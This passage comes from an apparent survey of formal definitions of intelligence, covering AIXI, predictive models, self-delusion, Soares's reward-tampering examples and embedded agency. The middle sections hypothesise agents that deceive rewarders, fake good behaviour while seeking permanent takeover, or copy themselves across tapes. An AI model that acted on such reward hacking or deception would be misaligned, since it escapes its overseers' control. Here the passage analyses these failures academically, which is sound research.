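In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares definitions by criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap instead of looking for what they share. Carnap thought that a proposed definition of a vague concept could be more or less satisfactory, but not right or wrong. For him, a good definition is close to ordinary usage, exact, simple, and useful for stating general scientific laws. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but unrelated to what people mean by the word. A definition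 may depart somewhat from ordinary usage if this helps science, as when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish.

Chen sorts existing definitions of intelligence into six groups: scoring well on IQ tests, solving complex problems, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently, and predicting. The predictive definition explains a great deal and is practical to test, but it leaves open how predictions lead to behaviour or benefit the predictor. Chen's Extended Predictive Hypothesis defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with "gainability", the ability to benefit from those predictions.

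This repair is sensible, but it brings back most of the interaction loop, since a system can benefit only if it has a goal and some way of acting on it. Alternatively, "intelligence" may be one word for two concepts, as Carnap concluded about his own example, "probability". He thought people used it for both the degree to which evidence supports a claim and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no broader concept covered both. Part of the dispute would then be verbal, but not all of it, because some researchers claim that a good enough predictor needs very little added to become a good agent.

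### How far prediction goes

AIXI combines a universal predictor with an exhaustive search through possible plans. If the predictor is the hard part, then most of the work of building general intelligence is training better predictors. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) develop this argument most fully in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*.

The argument starts with a network trained to predict sequences from many different sources. Suppose half the coins in the training data land heads nine times in ten, the other half land heads one time in ten, and the sequences don't come with labels saying which kind of coin produced them. To predict well, the network has to infer the kind of coin from the tosses so far. After a single head, the probability that the coin favours heads is 0.9, so the best prediction for a second head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A network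 that reaches the lowest possible prediction error must output exactly this probability, even though its weights no longer change. In experiments with simple coin-flip sequences, trained networks' predictions agreed with the exact calculation, and their internal states could be matched to the counts of heads and tails.

In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues extended the idea to all computable sources. They ran random bits as programs on a universal Turing machine and trained networks on the output. As in Legg and Veness's test, sampling programs at random weights them as the universal prior does. They capped the programs' length and running time, and proved that the distribution of the data converges to the universal prior as the caps rise.

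Most random programs produce trivial output, so running them is a slow way to collect useful data. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that the programs need not be sampled uniformly. Under mild conditions, a sampling scheme that gives every finite program some chance still produces a universal prior, though for a different reference machine. A scheme based on simple statistics of program text yielded 137 times as many non-trivial programs as uniform sampling. Genewein and colleagues see training language models on text, code and mathematics as similar, with human writers doing the sampling.

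Some of the evidence comes from data compression. A predictor can serve as a compressor, because a symbol it gave probability p can be stored in about −log₂ p bits. Chinchilla 70B, a language model trained only on text, compressed image data to 48.0% of its original size and audio to 21.0%. PNG, which was designed for images, compressed the same images to 61.7%, and FLAC, which was designed for audio, compressed the audio to 30.3%. The model had evidently learned patterns that are not specific to text. But Kolmogorov complexity counts the whole program, and with the model's own size included, the compressed images take up about 140 times as much space as the originals. The test files were one gigabyte each, so a fair comparison would need far more data, so that the model's size added less per byte.

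*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) disputes the step from low prediction error to universal prediction. Minimising the error makes a model match whatever distribution its training data came from, which need not be the universal prior. Wan and Mei try to connect the two by building a family of programs around a trained model and showing that their combined weight is part of the universal prior. Improving the model increases this weight, but the paper objects that an estimate can keep rising without ever getting close to the true value. The match can also fail quickly outside the training data. Genewein and colleagues report a test in which transformers, the type of network behind most language models, had learned to predict sequences of 256 symbols almost perfectly. They failed badly on sequences of 1,024, while the exact Bayesian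 method worked at any length.

The strongest evidence that a predictor can act comes from chess. Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer on positions from 10 million games, which the chess program Stockfish had evaluated. Without search, the largest version reached a rating of 2299 in a tournament among chess programs and solved 95.4% of a set of puzzles. Hardly any of the test positions had appeared in training, so the network must have learned to approximate some of Stockfish's look-ahead. It remained well below Stockfish, which scored 2711 with a twentieth of a second per move.

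### Why watching an expert is not enough

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show where the step from predicting to acting can go wrong. In their example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model observes many rounds but is not given the expert's information. It correctly predicts that the expert will open each box with probability ½ and will then find the prize.

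Now the model takes the expert's place. It picks a box by sampling from its own prediction, say box 1, and then predicts what is inside. In its data, whoever opened box 1 found the prize there, so it is certain of a prize. It would have been equally certain about box 2. The model has taken its own arbitrary choice as evidence of where the prize is:

```
The expert opens box 1:     P(prize in 1 | a = 1)      =  (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0)  =  1

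The model opens box 1:      P(prize in 1 | do(a = 1))  =  ½
```

The notation do(a = 1) means that the action was set from outside, without the knowledge that normally informs it. A model that uses the first line where it needs the second produces what Ortega and colleagues call a self-delusion. Their other example is an imaginary fast-food chatbot. It says that cheeseburgers are on the menu, then accepts the customer's correction that the menu has tacos instead. When asked again, it says cheeseburgers, because it treats its own earlier statement as evidence about the menu.

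The remedy is for the agent to update only on the consequences of its actions, not on the fact that it chose them. Hutter's formalism already does this, because a program for an environment gains or loses weight only through the observations and rewards it predicts. The problem arises when someone trains a single model on whole transcripts, including the actions, and then lets it act. The remedy also requires knowing the causal structure, and data that contain only choices and outcomes don't show that the expert had inside information. The delusion disappears when the model's input includes what the expert saw, such as a label on the winning box.

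In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues list the ability to share recorded experience as an advantage of digital minds, but they add the same warning, that records of another agent's actions can be causally insufficient for learning to make decisions. In one version of the chess network's training data, Stockfish had evaluated the possible moves in each position, including moves that nobody had played, so the network did not have to infer from the players' choices what would have happened otherwise. This helps to explain why it did so well.

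Even a model that treats its actions correctly can lead a planner to choose badly. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has a safe action that gives a reward of 1 half the time and an unfamiliar one that does so nine times in ten. All the training data come from the safe action. The model predicts that action's results perfectly, so its measured error is zero, but it assigns the unfamiliar action only a one in ten chance of reward. A planner that relies on the model always chooses the safe action and loses 0.4 per round on average. Conversely, if the model overestimates the reward from an untried action, the planner will tend to choose that action because of the error.

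Suwandi also proves how much of a predictor's accuracy survives when an agent starts to use it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's estimate of a policy's total reward is wrong by at most

```
δ  +  √(0.35 · c · η)
```

Here η is the model's average excess error in training, in bits per episode. The number c ≥ 1 is a freely chosen limit on how many times more often the new policy reaches a situation than the training policy did, and δ is the probability that the new policy ends up in a situation that exceeds this limit. With η = 0.01 and δ = 0, the error is at most 0.06 if c is 1, 0.19 if c is 10 and 0.59 if c is 100. If the new policy is certain to reach a situation that never occurs in training, δ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

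A model can have a low average error in training and still make large mistakes in complex environments, because the prior treats them as rare and they count for little in the average. Suwandi shows that even among computable environments, there are infinitely many for which the extra error can grow in proportion to 2^K(μ), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the environment's shortest program. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer may therefore have about a thousand times as much extra error.

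Genewein and colleagues accept that prediction alone is insufficient for action. They describe an experiment in which language models received up to a million tokens of expert demonstrations in six interactive tasks. The models of the time could explain how to play noughts and crosses perfectly, yet they played it badly, and more demonstrations often did not help. The review calls this a "knowing–doing gap" and does not attribute it to self-delusion alone. Some researchers try to close the gap by relying even more on prediction, as in Self-AIXI, an agent that also predicts its own actions. Pedro Ortega has since proposed a version of Solomonoff induction for transcripts of interaction, in which an agent updates its beliefs only on the world's responses, but nobody had tested it when the review appeared.

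Conversely, Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be recovered from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a lever opens a door 70% of the time, and the agent must choose between two goals for the next 100 pulls. The first is that the door opens at most 50 times, and the second is that it opens more than 50 times. A competent agent chooses the second. If the threshold rises from 50 to 90, it chooses the first, and the threshold at which it switches reveals the 70% probability. An agent that pursues only immediate goals need not have such a model.

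Acting well in general therefore requires an agent to predict the effects of actions it might take, including many that nobody has tried. To learn these effects, it usually needs to act, or to have data from someone who tried the alternatives. This favours the interaction loop as a description of the task, even if most of the computation in a successful agent turns out to be prediction.

### Learning with limited experience and resources

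In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can give a system skill at almost any task by building in knowledge or adding training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its initial knowledge, how much experience it had and how far the tasks go beyond that experience. If two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same strength at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

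The AI researcher Pei Wang emphasises scarcity in his definition of intelligence, which is number 16 among the AI researchers' definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection. He defines it as the ability of an information-processing system "to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". AIXI falls outside this definition because, although it may lack knowledge, it has unlimited memory and time. Four more of the eighteen definitions by AI researchers mention such limits. Ray Kurzweil's refers to limited resources, "including time", Newell and Simon's to limits of speed and complexity, David Poole's to finite computation, and Lenat and Feigenbaum's to finding a solution rapidly. Scarcity still isn't among the three common features that Legg and Hutter extracted.

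The best argument for this view is that almost anything can solve a problem given unlimited time. If a program can check whether an answer is correct, a universal search through possible lines of reasoning will find an answer whenever one exists. According to *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, the search takes about 2^ℓ × T, where T is the time needed to carry out the successful line of reasoning and ℓ is the number of bits needed to describe it. If T is one second and ℓ is 40 bits, the search takes about 35,000 years. Past experience can shorten the description, for instance by giving a short name to a piece of program that keeps proving useful. If this reduces ℓ to 20 bits, the search takes about 12 days. Learning therefore makes the problem solvable in practice, although it was already solvable in principle.

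Legg and Hutter partly accept this, observing that trying a vast number of possibilities may eventually solve a difficult problem without much intelligence. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows. Their measure favours quick learning, since an agent that takes longer to find the best action usually collects less reward. But it measures speed in cycles of interaction, so two agents with the same policy get the same score however much time or energy they use.

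A defender of the Legg–Hutter measure can reply that what an agent achieves and the resources it needs to run are separate questions, and that one can always report both. Efficiency must also be measured relative to something. To apply Chollet's definition, a tester must decide which tasks to include and how to measure the knowledge a system had at the start. Both choices raise the same difficulty as choosing a reference machine.

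Chollet's own test, ARC-AGI, began as a set of static puzzles. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised solutions are of little use. Even here, efficient learning is not sharply distinct from prediction. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) uses a neural network to approximate the best possible compression algorithm and solve the puzzles that way. It was inspired by the Hutter Prize, which pays people for compressing a file of Wikipedia text, on the premise that the ability to compress information amounts to intelligence.

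ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaces the puzzles with small grid games that come without instructions. The player has to find out by trial what each control does, what counts as winning and how to win, and then cope with later levels that add new elements. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so aimless experimenting lowers it. Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning has thus led to a test built on the interaction loop. But the games wait for the player's next move, so they measure how efficiently the player uses experience but not computing time, while Wang's definition requires efficiency with both.

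### Goals that observations cannot express

Soares denies the assumption, shared by everyone so far, that a score based on rewards shows how well an agent achieves its goals. In his example, an agent sees the world through a camera and gets a reward whenever smiling human faces appear in the picture. The designers want it to make people happy. An agent with a very high Legg–Hutter score would probably put a photograph of smiling people in front of the camera and keep it there, which would earn a perfect reward without making anyone happier.

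Having people hand out the rewards does not solve the problem. They could punish the agent whenever they caught it reaching for the controls, but a capable enough agent would then behave well while it looked for a way to take over permanently. More elaborate sensors only make deception harder. The agent achieves the intended goal only if that is the easiest way to get the reward, and designers are bad at ruling out easier ways. Soares cites an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in which an evolutionary search had to design an oscillating circuit. The search produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio and amplified the oscillations of nearby computers.

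In the formalism, an environment is a program that issues rewards, so if covering the camera brings the maximum reward, it is success by definition. A tester who dislikes this result should write a different environment, in which the reward depends on the simulated people instead of the picture. This works for tests on a computer, but not for an agent in the physical world, where the reward has to arrive through some device that the agent may be able to reach.

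Soares concludes that one has to judge an agent by what happens in the world, and his second example shows how hard that is. Suppose the goal is to make as much diamond as possible, and the score is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. This is far more precise than most human goals. But a universal agent's hypothesis about the world is a Turing machine together with a history of actions and observations, and nothing in the machine's table of rules is labelled "carbon". To apply the score, someone has to find the part of the computation that represents atoms.

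The *ontology identification problem* is how to locate the things a goal refers to in a model of the world that may describe them in quite different terms. The problem would remain even if the model were perfect. A model based on quantum mechanics has no atoms among its basic elements, only patterns that correspond more or less closely to atoms, as certain collections of molecules correspond to what people call water. The correspondence may be convoluted and full of borderline cases. The designers cannot fix the description in advance, because an agent meant to surpass their scientific knowledge must be able to discover that their physics is wrong.

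A reader of the paper, benjyhirsch, proposed a way to keep the interaction loop. An agent can base its decisions only on its history of observations and actions, so its values might as well be a function of that history. Let V be any rule that assigns a reward to each history. Adding up the rewards that V gives an agent in every environment, weighted by simplicity as before, produces a separate measure of effectiveness for each V. If most choices of V favour agents that take over their own cameras, the fault lies in those values rather than in the agents.

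The proposal does more than rename the reward, because histories contain actions as well as observations. Suppose one agent sees ten smiles after telling a joke, and another sees ten smiles after taping up a photograph of them. A reward based only on what the agents see treats them the same, but V can take their actions into account and assign zero to the second.

Soares agreed that the measure was well defined and asked where the right V would come from. For diamonds, V would have to combine a stream of camera images with prior knowledge to work out the probable state of the world, then find the diamonds in it and count them. He wrote that a function that can do all this is "most of an AGI". Calling it a value function only moves the ontology identification problem to another part of the system.

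Soares and benjyhirsch were partly answering different questions. An agent can use only its history to choose its next action, so benjyhirsch's V can in principle guide it as well as anything could. But someone judging whether the agent achieved its goal may know more than the agent does. An agent could go through exactly the same history in two different worlds, ending with a certificate that its vault is full of diamonds. In one world the certificate is true, and in the other the vault is full of glass. Any function of the history must give both outcomes the same score, although by Soares's standard the agent achieved its goal in only one of them.

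## What changes when the environment computes the agent

In the Legg–Hutter measure, an agent affects its environment only through the actions it sends. On a physical computer, calculating those actions also uses electricity, gives off heat and takes up space, and these effects sometimes determine whether the agent succeeds.

### The Heating Up game

Soares illustrates this with the *Heating Up game*, in which an agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize, for a reward of 1. Action X opens the box and takes all ten, for a reward of 10, but the agent can perform X only after a very long calculation. It must reverse a hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that recovering it usually means trying an enormous number of candidates. The box also contains a thermometer. If the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys itself and the reward is 0 whatever the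 agent does.

No environment in the Legg–Hutter measure represents the Heating Up game. Suppose two computers play it. One has the answer to the hash stored in memory, and the other tries billions of candidates until it finds the answer. Both then send the same action, X. In the formalism an agent is its policy, and these computers have the same policy, so they get the same score in every environment. In the Heating Up game, however, the first earns 10 and the second earns 0.

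benjyhirsch, the reader who proposed defining values over histories, suggested treating heat as one more observation. If the computer has a temperature sensor and the readings are part of its input, the agent can learn from experience that certain actions go with certain readings.

This works quite well for a single machine. A deterministic computer that receives the same history does the same calculation and gives off roughly the same heat. Some program can therefore compute the temperature from the history alone, by simulating the computer's hardware along with the box. After enough rounds, the agent could learn that trying for all ten prizes tends to ruin the box.

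The reply fails when a tester wants to compare agents. A program that simulates the searching computer will report a high temperature even if the tester connects the computer that has the stored answer instead. Each agent would need its own environment, but the measure scores all agents in the same environments. The sensor reading also comes too late to save the box in a single round, because the heat builds up during the calculation and the next observation arrives only afterwards. For AIXI, no suitable program exists. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that an environment that runs AIXI falls outside the class of environments that AIXI considers.

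### The anvil problem

The best-known objection of this kind comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Anvil Problem*, an Alignment Forum entry, quotes his prediction that AIXI, like its bounded version AIXItl, would eventually "drop an anvil" on its own head out of curiosity. AIXI's formula has a "max" for every future cycle, so it assumes that the agent will keep choosing the best action until the end of its life. The formula has no term for a future in which the computer that should find the maximum has been destroyed.

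In an interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau noted that even an agent outside its environment, such as AIXI, can predict that an anvil will destroy its robot body. The agent's sensors and motors are part of the environment, and without them it would receive no more information or reward. He considered the traditional framework fairly safe as long as nothing can age, drug, heat or break the agent's brain.

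Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture stop without producing another observation, so the probabilities of all the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it will die. If the programs that fit the history have a total weight of 1/8, and those among them that would stop after the next action have a weight of 1/32, the estimate is 1/4. A dead agent collects no reward, so an agent has a reason to avoid actions that might kill it if its rewards are all positive, and to seek them out if its rewards are all negative.

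The anvil might also leave the computer running but damaged. AIXI can consider a world in which its observations stop, but not one in which it keeps acting under a different decision rule. Hutter suggested having a person watch AIXI and reduce its reward as soon as it starts to lift the anvil. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob Bensinger objects that punishment is too late once the anvil has fallen, and that AIXI would still be certain that damage to its body could never corrupt its memories. An agent trained this way might avoid anvils but still approach a magnet strong enough to damage its memory.

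*Anvil Problem* also mentions a possible repair, redefining what AIXI does after a history that contains actions it would not have chosen. Engineers would first interfere harmlessly with its computer, so that its arm sometimes did not move as the formula specified. The modified agent would work out from its observations what it should have done, and compare this with what it saw its arm do. It could then learn which physical events cause a mismatch, and infer that a falling anvil would cause a permanent one. Such an agent could protect its computer without representing its own choices as physical events, but it would need this early interference and a trustworthy record of its observations.

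### A predictor that rules out its own world

AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it can consider every computable world and is in effect larger than all of them. A computer inside a world is smaller than that world. Soares shows what happens if one simply limits the theory's computing power, as AIXItl does by capping a program's length and its steps per turn, *t*.

To make one prediction, the predictor has to run every program within the limits, which takes more than *t* steps. A world that contains the predictor has to carry out those steps along with everything else that happens, so it also takes more than *t* steps per turn. The predictor therefore rules out this world from the start, and Soares writes that it would "assign zero probability to its own existence". With a thousand programs and a limit of a million steps, for example, the predictor needs about a billion steps per turn,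 a thousand times the limit. Raising the limit doesn't help, because the predictor slows down in proportion. Evidence doesn't help either, because no observation can raise a probability of zero.

The argument applies only to exact simulations of the world. A program that needs much less computation might represent the predictor as a warm box in a laboratory and still predict most observations well. Demski and Garrabrant cite a guarantee that covers this case. Over any number of turns, a Bayesian predictor does worse than a given program in its mixture by at most the negative logarithm of that program's initial weight. If the approximate program starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the predictor does worse by at most 10 bits in total, whether or not the true world is among the hypotheses.

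However, the guarantee covers only predictions. When the true world is missing from the mixture, the predictor's beliefs can swing back and forth forever, and its estimates of hidden causes may be badly wrong. The known results about how well AIXI acts all assume that the true world is in the mixture, so they don't show that an embedded agent approximating AIXI will act well, even if it predicts well.

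### Orseau and Ring's measure

The most direct response to these problems is a new measure in which the environment runs the agent. Orseau and Ring derive one in three stages in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012).

They begin by giving the agent limited resources, an idea they take from Stuart Russell's work on bounded optimality. A policy must now be a program that fits in *l* bits of memory and finishes within a fixed number of steps per cycle. It outputs an action and also the program that will run in the next cycle. This could be the same program with the latest observation written into it, or a completely different one. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proved that an agent with unlimited resources and a calculation that its environment cannot touch never chooses to change its policy, because it has nothing to gain. An agent with little time or memory does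 have something to gain, since a faster program may earn more. The value of the program πₜ after a history h is

```
V(πₜ, h)  =      Σ      πₜ(aₜ, πₜ₊₁ | oₜ₋₁)   Σ   ρ(oₜ | h aₜ) · [γₜ u(h aₜ oₜ) + V(πₜ₊₁, h aₜ oₜ)]
              aₜ, πₜ₊₁                        oₜ
```

Here ρ gives the probability of each observation. It can be a universal prior adjusted to include what the designers know about the world. The utility u, a number between 0 and 1, replaces the reward, and the discounts γₜ keep the total finite. Otherwise the formula averages over what the agent and the environment might do, as in the Legg–Hutter measure.

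In the second stage, the agent is *space-embedded*, meaning that the environment stores its code and memory. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, an earlier paper by Ring and Orseau, had already let the environment read and rewrite an agent's program. The current program πₜ now only proposes a successor, π′ₜ, and the environment determines which program, πₜ₊₁, runs next. That program may be the proposed one, or it may differ because a technician installed an update or a cosmic ray flipped a bit.

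This makes separate actions and observations unnecessary. The environment can read anything in the agent's memory, including a note that says "turn left", so the proposed memory contents can serve as the action. The environment can also write anything there, including a picture from a camera, so the new memory contents can serve as the observation. The formula becomes

```
V(πₜ, h)  =    Σ    πₜ(π′ₜ)    Σ    ρ(πₜ₊₁ | h π′ₜ) · [γₜ u(h π′ₜ πₜ₊₁) + V(πₜ₊₁, h π′ₜ πₜ₊₁)]
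              π′ₜ             πₜ₊₁
```

where h is now the sequence of earlier programs and proposals, up to and including πₜ. One idealisation remains. A separate machine with unlimited power still runs πₜ and delivers its proposal instantly.

The third stage removes this machine and makes the agent *space-time-embedded*. The environment itself now computes the proposal, so πₜ(π′ₜ) becomes one more probability that depends on the environment. The environment produces both the proposal and the next program, and nothing outside it happens in between, so the two steps can count as one. If πₜ now stands for the result of each combined step, and h for the sequence of earlier results, all that remains is

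```
V(h)  =   Σ   ρ(πₜ | h) · [γₜ u(h πₜ) + V(h πₜ)]
          πₜ
```

The best agent is the initial program π₁ of at most *l* bits with the highest value. The formula needs no time limit, because the environment determines how much the agent computes. The length limit applies only to the first step and represents the number of bits the programmers are willing to write. After that, the agent may grow as large as the environment allows.

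This measure can represent the Heating Up game. Suppose the utility is the share of the ten prizes that the agent gets, and the programmers are considering three programs. The first takes a single prize, so it is worth 0.1. The second searches at full speed and overheats 19 times out of 20, so it is worth 0.05. The third pauses whenever it gets warm and finishes before someone takes the box away four times out of five, so it is worth 0.8. Two programs that would eventually send the same action can have different values, because ρ describes what happens while they run.

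Orseau and Ring suggest treating the environment as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine uses this tape just like its other working tapes. No special interface connects the agent to the rest of the world, and no outside computer runs the agent. With more tapes, the same machine can hold several agents. Orseau and Ring also sketch an agent made of cells in the Game of Life.

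In either picture, the agent's boundary may become unclear as soon as the machine starts. The programmers choose π₁, but from then on πₜ only denotes whatever part of the world the utility function evaluates, which can be the whole world. An agent might copy itself to other tapes or abandon its original one. Orseau and Ring think their framework lets people formally discuss questions such as where the agent ends and what counts as its death, but they don't answer them.

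### No agent is best in every world

When an environment can read the agent's code, no reward-seeking agent can do at least as well in the long run as every other agent in every environment. Orseau and Ring prove this by constructing, for any agent with initial code c, an environment that first compares the code on the agent's tape with c. It then gives a reward of 0 in every cycle if the two match and 1 in every cycle if they differ. The agent that starts with c therefore averages 0 in this environment, while all others average 1.

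An environment that observes only actions can do something similar with simple agents, by simulating them and withholding the reward whenever they act as predicted. But no computable environment can simulate AIXI or predict coin tosses. Comparing two pieces of code requires neither simulation nor prediction, so the proof also covers agents that act at random and agents whose code only an infinitely powerful machine could run.

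Random behaviour helps against an environment that can change the agent's memory but not read its code. In a companion paper, *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring describe an environment that keeps resetting the agent's memory to the same state and gives a reward only when the agent's action differs from one it took earlier in that state. A deterministic agent always repeats the same action and earns nothing. With two possible actions, an agent that chooses by tossing a coin earns half the maximum reward on average.

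The same paper shows that such tampering is hard for an agent to notice. The agent can check whether it would have taken the actions in its memory, and if not, the memory is false. But an environment can let the history grow by ten steps, delete the last five, change one observation at the end, and repeat the process. Every remembered action is still one the agent would have taken, so the check fails to detect the tampering, however often it happens. The repair for the anvil problem depends on the same kind of check, so it is limited too.

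The result about code-reading environments shows that no agent is guaranteed to succeed in every environment, but it hardly affects average performance. A program for an environment that singles out one agent must contain or generate that agent's code. Under a universal prior, such an environment therefore has very little weight unless the agent's code is simple, so an agent can fail completely in an environment designed against it and still have the highest average.

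### Whether the model assumes too little

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, accept that the space-time-embedded model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions.

Hibbard had made the point more specifically in 2014, noting that the model contains the probabilities ρ but no method for calculating them. AIXI learns by treating its observations as evidence for or against particular programs. The model's equation has no separate observations, so it lacks this step. Hibbard preferred an agent that keeps its observations and actions and learns an approximate model of itself and its environment. Soares likewise objected that Orseau and Ring's problem requires someone to supply a ρ that already describes our beliefs about the world. Orseau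 and Ring concede that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", which they describe as the universe we live in.

One could use a universal prior for ρ, as they suggest, but this brings back the choice of reference machine and raises the new problem of where to put the agent. A Turing machine with a tape reserved for the agent has an obvious place for the initial program, but almost none of the programs in a universal prior have such a tape. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), which also treats the environment as a computation that simulates the agent, avoids choosing a reference machine by using the environment itself as one. However, complexity then depends on which environment the agent is in.

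Some people worried that the framework had lost the essence of an agent, which is to deal with inputs and outputs. Orseau replied in his interview with Muehlhauser that a system able to copy itself onto many computers and robots may have no single set of inputs and outputs that identifies it. He attributed any difficulty in using the framework to the real world rather than to the framework itself.

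Orseau and Ring's equation describes well what programmers do. They choose some initial bits, given what they believe about the world, and hope for good results. The equation works less well as a definition of *general* intelligence. Legg and Hutter's measure is general because it tests the same agent in many environments. In Orseau and Ring's measure, an agent has to be versatile only if ρ, which represents the programmers' beliefs, gives weight to many different worlds. If ρ describes one predictable world in detail, the best program may be a fixed list of instructions.

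Demski and Garrabrant also object that the measure defines an agent's intelligence from the standpoint of a kind of superintelligent designer, who thinks about reality from outside and selects an agent to put into it. They want a theory of how an agent should reason when it is already inside reality and has no such standpoint.

### The open problems of embedded agency

Demski and Garrabrant compare Alexei, a dualistic agent who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. They divide Emmy's difficulties into four areas: making decisions, modelling the world, delegating to successors and keeping her own parts under control. They warn that all four are aspects of a single problem.

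Emmy's model of the world has to fit inside her head, which is part of that world. Even if she knew the exact laws of physics and the starting state of the universe, she could work out only a few of the consequences. Her uncertainty about the rest is *logical uncertainty*. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, because it assigns probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what one knows. She needs rough models of things like tables and chairs, and a way to move between these and more detailed models. She also faces the ontology identification problem.

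Emmy can also improve herself or build a successor, and then she has to trust something more capable than she is. People do this in a small way when they plan a route to a new city and trust their future selves to handle each step. This trust is surprisingly difficult to make precise. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) illustrate the difficulty with what they call the *procrastination paradox*. They imagine an agent that wants someone to press a button and does not care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have proved that someone will press it later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent waits. Its next version is in the same position and waits too, as does every version after it, so nobody ever presses the button.

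The paradox arises because the agent accepts whatever its successor can prove. An agent that relies on formal logic cannot safely trust a successor with the same axioms this much. It would have to assume that its own axioms never prove anything false, and a result by the logician Kurt Gödel implies that any theory able to prove this about itself is inconsistent. But without that trust, the agent cannot justify even plainly harmless changes to its own code. One partial solution is to give each successor slightly weaker axioms, so an agent that starts seven levels up can rewrite itself only seven times. Fallenstein and Soares also describe a scheme without this limit, but it covers only a restricted class of statements, such as that the AI will not destroy the world before a given date.

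Some of Emmy's problems come from her own parts. If she needs money to save the world, she might create a subsystem whose only goal is to make money, and it could propose plans that bring in money but ruin the world. She might also create a subsystem with its own goals by accident, because a search through a large enough set of programs may find one.

### What an embedded agent could have done

Decisions remain the most puzzling of the four areas. AIXI compares actions by running each program in its mixture on different sequences of actions. A program for a dualistic environment accepts any sequence, so what would happen after each is well defined. But if a deterministic agent is part of a deterministic world, the state of the world fixes what the agent will do. Soares asks what it then means to say what would happen if the part of the world labelled "agent" acted differently.

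Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and wants as much money as possible. Suppose it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the $10. To calculate the probability of getting a certain amount if it takes the $5, it divides the probability of taking the $5 and getting that amount by the probability of taking the $5. Both probabilities are zero, so the result is undefined.

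Using logic instead of probability can make things worse. Suppose the agent knows its own program and the rules of the game. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time, the agent always takes the $5, even though this procedure looks sound.

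The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a system can prove that a statement is true whenever the system can prove it, then the system can prove the statement. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

1. Suppose that S has a proof. The agent will find it, see that $5 is more than $0, and take the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true, since taking the $5 does pay $5.
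3. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true, and the agent does not take the $10.
4. So a proof of S would make S true. The agent's own logic is strong enough to establish this.
5. By Löb's theorem, S therefore has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

This reasoning contains no mistakes. Because the agent never takes the $10, experience never contradicts its belief that the $10 would be worthless. An agent that looks for the shortest proofs first, and acts on whatever they show, will take the $10 in this simple game. But it can go wrong again if the game's rules are harder to analyse, because misleading proofs of this kind stay short even then.

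If no agent can be completely certain of what it will do, as is often suggested, the agent avoids dividing by zero, but its answers may still not be sensible. Suppose an agent almost always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It will expect turning right to go badly, because a damaged agent does many other things badly as well. It may turn left for that reason, regardless of what lies to the right.

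The agent can instead take each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, and observe what happens. In the five-and-ten problem, it would soon learn that the $10 note is worth $10. But doing something once at random can have different results from being the sort of agent that does it. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A random theft might go unpunished as an isolated fault, so the agent would learn from experience that stealing is profitable. But if its policy were to steal, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.

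People easily take the $10, even if all they can say about the alternative is that they would have to be blind to choose it. Demski and Garrabrant see this as a sign that people make decisions in a way that nobody has yet formalised.

Orseau and Ring's measure avoids the question by comparing initial programs instead of actions. It is based on what would happen if the tape had started with different bits, which is useful to a programmer who is about to fill the tape. But the programmer is part of the same world, as Orseau and Ring acknowledge. If that world is deterministic, the programmer will write only one program, and the alternative programs need explaining as much as the agent's other actions did.

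## Agents that predict their own actions

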